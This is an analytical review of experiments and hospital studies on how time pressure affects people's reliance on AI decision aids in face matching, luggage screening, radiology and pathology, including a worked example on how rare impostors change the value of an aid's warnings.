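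Clinicians had little time to explore the software's explanations, such as which measurements had contributed most to a warning, because of competing demands. They came to trust it instead by seeing how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it or reading about how its developers had tested it. The hospital's version also raised an alert only after signs of organ trouble appeared, so that clinicians could check the warning at the bedside.

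In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) worked with clinicians on the design of a tool for choosing antidepressants. The clinicians' busy schedules shaped what they wanted from the tool, and they did not want to decide whether to trust it every time they used it. The study did not measure reliance or time pressure.

Clinicians who decide in advance whether to trust a tool may rely on it about as much in a quiet hour as in a busy one. Time pressure would have its effect earlier, by leading them to adopt a general rule. The aerial surveillance experiments found a lasting habit of this kind. A study comparing busy and quiet hours could then find no difference, even though a hectic job had made all the clinicians more reliant on the tool.

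Busy professionals may also ignore the aid. Henry and colleagues note that users of most clinical alert systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns staff to the task. In a later evaluation of the sepsis system at five hospitals, clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of 31,591 alerts, but only 53% of alerts had one within an hour. A measure of reliance that includes only answered alerts would not show how often clinicians leave alerts unread, which is one of the most likely effects of a heavy workload.

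Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem by fixing when the recommendation appears, as Mastrianni and colleagues did in their trauma experiment. They point out that the right moment is harder to choose in a real emergency, where information about the patient keeps changing. A recommendation may be out of date by the time the doctor acts if it arrives too early, and may have no effect if it arrives too late.

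### Reading times in hospitals

Studies of imaging aids in hospitals often record how long radiologists take, because saving time is a reason to buy the software. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that reporting time for chest scans fell by 14.6% after a hospital introduced a commercial aid for assessing lung nodules. It fell by 25% for thoracic radiologists, who specialise in the chest, but rose by 7.1% for scans from the emergency department.

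The study measured reading time but not reliance, so it can't rule out that hurried radiologists used the aid as a substitute for looking. If they did, one might expect the largest time savings in the emergency department, and the study found the opposite. But emergency doctors usually order chest scans for reasons other than nodules, and an aid that points out small nodules may give the radiologist more to check and write down.

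Radiologists can spend less time per case because an aid helps them or because they check less. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes software that drafted radiologists' reports and made documentation 15.5% more efficient. Other radiologists reviewed 800 imaging studies and found no significant difference in accuracy between those reported with and without a draft. That makes a large loss of quality unlikely, but 800 studies are too few to rule out an increase in rare mistakes. The research did not measure how often radiologists accepted a wrong statement in a draft, which could be done by counting the draft errors that remain in the signed reports.

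Counting what radiologists find has a similar weakness. Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening* describes a prospective trial that compared reading times and in which radiologists found significantly more suspicious nodules with an aid. The total does not measure reliance, because the extra nodules could be ones the radiologists would have missed or harmless spots they accepted because the software had marked them.

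Some hospitals reduce radiologists' workload by letting software handle some cases alone. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports on a Spanish study of over 30,000 women. In one of the study's two strategies, software declared low-risk mammograms normal, and radiologists read only the rest, with the software's support. The researchers measured workload, cancer detection and recall rates. The remaining cases are harder on average, as at the border gate, so radiologists may agree with the software less often than before even if they are just as willing to follow it.

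### Fewer rejected alarms

Among hospital studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) comes closest to measuring both reliance and time pressure. It followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system gradually introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive results and 97% of its negative ones.

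Radiologists agreed with the positive results more often over time, rejecting 30% at first but only 12% by the second year. During the study, the number of scans grew by 16% and the average number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while the speed of diagnosis stayed the same.

Busier radiologists may have deferred to the software more, but the figures have other possible explanations. Radiologists were also gaining experience with the software, and some may have learned that their early doubts were mistaken. And if total volume rose by 16% while the number of scans each radiologist read nearly doubled, the number of radiologists reading these scans in a given month must have fallen by about 40%. Those who remained may have been better at spotting clots, or may have liked the software more.

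The agreement rates also include answers that radiologists would have given without the software, especially on scans without a clot. The fall in rejected alarms doesn't show whether decisions got better or worse. Suppose 15 of every 100 positive results are false alarms. A radiologist who rejects 30 must be dismissing at least 15 real clots, while one who rejects 12 must be accepting at least 3 false alarms. Moving from 30 to 12 could then be a large improvement, even though it means greater reliance on the software and possibly more automation bias. If only 5 in 100 were false alarms, radiologists would still be rejecting too many in the second year.

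A stronger test would compare how often the same radiologist rejects the aid's output on busy and quiet shifts within a single month, and have independent experts review a sample of the scans. The comparison would largely remove the effects of growing experience and changing staff. Busy shifts might still bring sicker patients with more obvious clots, and agreement with the aid would then rise with workload even if nobody deferred to it more.

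## Comparing the findings across tasks

The table below compares the main time-pressure experiments. Where a cell gives two figures, the first is for the least time pressure and the second for the most. Advice came either before or after the person's own inspection. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Experiment | People | Time allowed | Unaided accuracy | Aid alone | Advice | Aid errors per person | Assisted accuracy | Switching or reliance | Aid errors accepted |
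|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial search, 2009 | – | – | – | High or low | – | – | Rose with good aid, fell with poor | Rose | – |
| Luggage, 2020, first experiment | – | 9 or 4.5 s | Fell | High or low | Before | – | Fell | – | – |
| Luggage, 2020, second experiment | – | 9 or 4.5 s | Fell | High or low | After | – | No fall found | – | – |
| Luggage, brief displays, 2019 | 60 | 3 to 0.25 s | Fell | 90% or 60% | With the bag | 20 or 80 per type of aid | Fell | Benefit of aid constant | – |
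| Luggage, Rieger and colleagues | 45 | 10 or 5 s | 90.4%, 83.7% (aided and unaided combined) | 85% | Before | 18 | Fell | No rise found | Too few misses to tell |
| Letters in a simulated scan | – | Low or high pressure | Fell | High | – | – | No fall found | Less searching | – |
| Faces, Hua and colleagues | 129 | 10, 5 or 2 s | 67.6%, 62.8% | 92.3% | After | 6 | 79.8%, 77.6% | Switch rate 14.8%, 17.7%; adoption share 0.49, 0.50 | 31%, 44% of right answers given up (not significant) |
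| Faces, Adelaide thesis | 56 | 10, 5 or 2 s | 84.5% overall | 92.3% | After | – | 89.1% overall | Switch rate 7.1%, 8.2% (not significant) | – |
| Tumour estimates, Rosbach and colleagues | 28 | No limit or 10 s | Error of 13.6, 15.3 points | Varied by image | Two weeks after | – | Error of 11.7, 12.2 points | Reliance score 0.49, 0.55 | 19, 19 harmful switches |
| Logic puzzles, advice-first | 316 in all groups | No timers or timers | Score of 0.66, 0.51 | 0.70 | Before | About 6, 12 | Score of 0.77, 0.74 | – | 41%, 59% |
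| Logic puzzles, judgment-first | As above | No timers or timers | As above | 0.70 | After | About 6, 9 | Score of 0.79, 0.76 | – | 36%, 44% |

Calculating an adoption share for each time limit requires the aid's accuracy and people's accuracy with and without the aid at that limit. Only the experiment by Hua and colleagues gives a usable result, with the share staying at about half across time limits. The thesis figures, pooled over viewing times, give (89.1 − 84.5) ÷ (92.3 − 84.5) = 0.59, but the thesis's switch rates suggest only about a third. The two methods disagree because the formula assumes that people are equally likely to switch to the aid's answer whether it is right or wrong.

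That assumption fails badly for the logic puzzles. Without timers, advice-first participants gained 0.11 over people working alone, whereas always following the aid would have gained them only 0.04. The formula then gives an adoption share of 2.75 without timers and 1.21 with them, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1. These participants did better than the aid by following its good advice and rejecting much of the bad.

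In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, the aid and its users were too close in accuracy for a reliable estimate of the adoption share. They differed by about 3 points, so a 1-point error in assisted accuracy would change the estimate by 0.3. Researchers could avoid all these problems by publishing, for each time limit, how many times users disagreed with the aid and how many of those disagreements ended with the aid's answer.

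### Haste lowers unaided accuracy

This claim has support in every task. How much accuracy falls depends on the material as well as the time limit, and the drop was too small to detect on the easier face test in the Adelaide thesis. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional facial examiners, like novices, matched faces less accurately after 2 seconds than after 30.

The evidence is weakest for the tumour estimates. The loss in unaided estimates was only just significant, and when Rosbach and colleagues analysed aided and unaided estimates together, they found no significant effect of time pressure (p = 0.19).

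### An aid offsets some of the loss

The next table compares the loss from haste with and without an aid, where the published averages allow it.

| | Loss without aid | Loss with aid | Share offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Hua and colleagues | 4.8 points | 2.2 points | 54% |
| Tumour estimates | 1.7 points of error | 0.5 points of error | 72% |
| Logic puzzles, either order | 0.15 | 0.03 | 80% |

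People who side with an aid in half of all disagreements, whether or not they are hurried, lose about half as much from time pressure as people working alone. The 54% for faces is therefore not evidence of greater willingness to follow advice. The 72% for tumour estimates is very uncertain, because the aid's benefit didn't differ significantly between the two time conditions.

The baggage-screening results are less consistent. An aid seemed to eliminate the accuracy loss from time pressure when its advice came after the inspection, but not to reduce it at all when the advice came before. The samples may have been too small to show a reduction in the second case. Someone who defers to the aid in 30% of disagreements would lose 4.7 points under time pressure, compared with 6.7 for an unaided person, and few of these experiments could detect a 2-point difference.

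### Haste makes people readier to accept advice

Support for this claim is much weaker. The best evidence comes from aerial search, where hurried people with a good aid did better than unhurried ones. Extra mistakes alone can't explain that result. In the logic puzzles, participants who saw advice first accepted far more of the poor recommendations when they were timed, though some of them would have made the same mistakes without the advice.

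Across face matching, medicine and baggage screening, the only measured rise in reliance under time pressure that extra mistakes don't readily explain was in tumour estimates. That result comes from a single experiment with 28 people, and less steady estimates may account for part of it. The face-matching averages are consistent with a small rise in willingness to follow the aid, but also with no rise. Rieger and colleagues looked for greater dependence on the aid in luggage screening and found none. The letter-search experiments don't separate willingness to follow the aid from the other effects of a deadline.

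The comparison of masks with short displays suggested that people may defer more only when their own performance drops a lot. The logic puzzles fit that idea, because timers lowered the scores of people working alone by 0.15 of a point per puzzle, and people with an aid followed its poor advice more often when timed. Luggage screening also fits, because a time limit that lowered performance by almost 7 points had no clear effect on willingness to defer.

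The tumour estimates don't fit this pattern, because reliance rose even though time pressure barely lowered unaided accuracy. The comparison is also only suggestive, because the experiments differ in many other ways. A proper test would use one task and one aid, with time limits chosen to lower unaided accuracy by 5, 10 and 15 points. It would also be fairer to match experiments on how much time pressure lowers unaided accuracy than on the number of seconds allowed.

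### Meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools many experiments, and could in principle show whether the effect of time pressure varies between tasks. The best-known one on people working with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which covers 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but results varied widely. Combinations did worse than the better partner in tasks that required a decision, and did better in tasks that involved creating content. They also tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

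Those comparisons cover the type of task and the relative strength of the person and the aid, but not time pressure. Face matching, image reading and baggage screening are all decision tasks, so the contrast with creative work doesn't help to distinguish them. The finding about relative strength is more useful because time pressure can change whether the person or the aid is stronger. In the experiment by Rieger and colleagues, people's sensitivity was higher than the aid's when they had 10 seconds per bag but lower when they had 5. A deadline can therefore move people from conditions in which teams usually gain to ones in which they usually perform worse than the aid, even if people are no more or less willing to follow it.

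*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments on how people respond to alarms. It relates their behaviour to the aid's reliability, not to time pressure. When a larger share of the alarms were correct, people more often followed them without checking, with a slope of 0.74. If that is an ordinary regression slope, the rate of following alarms without checking rises by about 7 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of correct alarms. The slope for accepting the absence of an alarm was 0.89. People also checked other information more often when the aid was less reliable.

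Time pressure should matter mainly by affecting how much people check the aid. In Schuler's experiments, participants had to detect threats while keeping a tracking task under control, and they accepted some loss of accuracy to give the tracking more attention. A deadline creates a similar trade-off, because time spent checking leaves less for the rest of the task.

### Why a result in one task may not hold in another

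Tasks differ in how easily people can check an aid's advice. A warning with a frame around the object is quicker to check than a warning without one. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants could not look at the faces again to check the advice, however long the faces had been displayed. If time pressure increases reliance mainly by making people check less, this experiment could not have detected that effect. A border officer can still see the traveller and the passport, and might well check less when the queue is long.

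Time pressure also affects the tasks differently. People who search a bag or a scan in a hurry may leave part of the image unexamined. An aid that marks a location can make up for this by directing their attention to a place they would have missed. In face matching, the two faces appear side by side, so there is no target to search for. A short display instead limits how much detail people can take in, and an aid that only answers "different" doesn't show them where to look.

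People can move partway towards an aid's advice when they give an estimate, but not when they answer yes or no. Suppose a pathologist first puts the tumour share at 60% and the aid's estimate is 40%. Moving 49% of the way gives a final estimate of 50.2%, and moving 55% of the way gives 49%. The second shows more reliance, but both are far above the 25% that the DNA test requires, so the patient's treatment is the same. Rosbach and colleagues describe their participants as "largely unwilling" to accept advice that contradicted their first judgment about the threshold, although the same people had reliance scores of about a half on the percentage scale. A rise of 0.06 in that score is therefore a poor guide to how many more passport officers would change "different" to "same".

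Training matters more in some jobs than in others. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) review studies in which passport officers, notaries and cashiers matched faces no better than untrained people. German passport officers outperformed novices in one study, though those with longer service did worse. But certified baggage screeners find far more weapons than students do. Results from students are therefore a better guide to the unaided skill of passport officers than of baggage screeners, and a poor guide to that of pathologists or specialist facial examiners.

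The consequences of errors differ too. Most of these experiments treat a missed threat and a false alarm as equally bad. At an airport, a missed threat may let a weapon onto a plane, while a false alarm delays a passenger by a few minutes. A false alarm is more serious when it leads to an unnecessary biopsy than to an unnecessary bag search. People who know these consequences should accept some kinds of advice more readily than others, whatever the time limit, and how much more readily depends on how rare the target is.

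### When the target is rare

Half of the face pairs in Hua and colleagues' study were mismatches, or pairs of different people. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, estimates that fewer than 1% of real passengers present one. Suppose an aid is right on 92.3% of both matching and mismatched pairs. Suppose also that a person working alone spots 60% of mismatches and wrongly suspects 10% of matching pairs, and that the person's errors are independent of the aid's. The 60% and 10% rates are invented, and the table uses them at both levels of prevalence.

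| Per 1,000 pairs | 50% mismatches | 1% mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches | 500 | 10 |
| Aid wrongly answers "same" | 38.5 | 0.8 |
| Aid wrongly answers "different" | 38.5 | 76.2 |
| All aid errors | 77 | 77 |
| Aid's "same" answers that are right | 92% | 99.9% |
| Aid's "different" answers that are right | 92% | 11% |
| Person says "same", aid says "different" | 219 | 72 |
| Share of these disagreements in which the aid is right | 84% | 5% |

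The aid makes 77 errors per thousand pairs whether mismatches are common or rare. When they are rare, very few of those errors are the dangerous kind, in which the aid labels two different people "same". If 1% of pairs are mismatches, a person sees one such error in about 1,300 pairs. Participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues took 21.6 minutes on average for 78 pairs, and at that pace they would see one about every six hours.

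An event that one officer rarely sees can happen often across an airport. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, report that London's Heathrow Airport handled more than 235,000 international passengers a day in July 2023. If 1% of them carried someone else's passport, this aid would wrongly label about 180 pairs a day "same".

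The rarity of impostors also changes when people should defer to the aid. When half the pairs are mismatched, someone who sees a match but defers to the aid's answer of "different" is right 84% of the time. If only 1% of pairs were mismatched, the same person would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Deferring would then make sense only if letting an impostor through were at least 19 times as bad as stopping a genuine traveller, which a border agency may well believe. Deferring more often to "different" answers improves accuracy in the laboratory, but at the border it would lower accuracy while catching more impostors.

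People seem to respond to such changes in an aid's value. If Schuler's slope of 0.74 applied to faces, and the share of the aid's "different" answers that were correct fell from 92% to 11%, people would accept those answers without checking about 60 percentage points less often. No effect of time pressure in the experiments was nearly that large.

People's own judgment is also less accurate on rare targets. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed nearly half of the mismatches when mismatches made up 10% of pairs, but a quarter when they made up 50%. *You shall not pass* found that people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, even when matches were the rarer kind, so the problem isn't specific to mismatches.

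Mueller and colleagues tested the effect of an aid under these conditions. Their participants judged 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatches. They first answered without the aid, then saw the faces again with its output and answered a second time. The aid made no errors, and participants knew that its accuracy in similar tests was above 99.9%. Following it every time would have given a perfect score, but nobody achieved one.

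One group saw only the aid's label, "match" or "mismatch", and another saw a similarity score between 0 and 1. The aid improved both groups' sensitivity about equally. However, the group that saw only labels leaned more towards "match", even in their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the aid's advice on that pair. Most of the shift came early in the session. The aid's output on earlier pairs apparently influenced how people judged later ones.

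This is a problem for judgment-first experiments in general, because they treat the first answer as free of the aid's influence. If time pressure made people learn the aid's pattern of answers faster, their first answers would agree with it more often, and the switch rate could fall even as the aid's influence grew.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that users should always see the similarity score, because an aid's answer without it can bias them. But in their third experiment, another 111 people judged the same pairs with no aid and leaned towards "match" about as much as the group that saw answers without scores. The rarity of mismatches may therefore cause the bias by itself, and showing the score may reduce it. The comparison isn't exact, because the people without an aid had already rated the similarity of every pair.

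The experiment also provides evidence on whether doing badly at a task makes people defer to an aid. When an aid is never wrong, the share of a person's mistakes that it corrects is close to the adoption share. The share of mistakes corrected was higher among people who were better at the task (r = 0.37), so weaker face matchers tended to follow the aid less, although they needed it more. Participants' answers to a questionnaire on trust in AI did not predict this share.

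Kokje, Lermer and colleagues directly compared blocks in which 50%, 10% or 5% of pairs were mismatches. Their 78 participants worked with an aid and did not know the rates. Accuracy did not differ significantly between blocks, but participants were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare. The 5% block contained only two mismatches, and the aid was wrong on one of them, so the experiment can't show much about how people handle the aid's rare dangerous errors.

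Neither of these experiments hurried its participants. Fysh and Bindemann combined rare mismatches with time targets, but did not provide an aid. An experiment that combined rare mismatches, time pressure and an aid would have to be very large. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the 129 participants made 3,354 judgments at each viewing time and saw 129 wrong "same" answers from the aid. If only 1% of pairs were mismatches, researchers using the same aid would need about 168,000 judgments per viewing time to collect as many wrong "same" answers.
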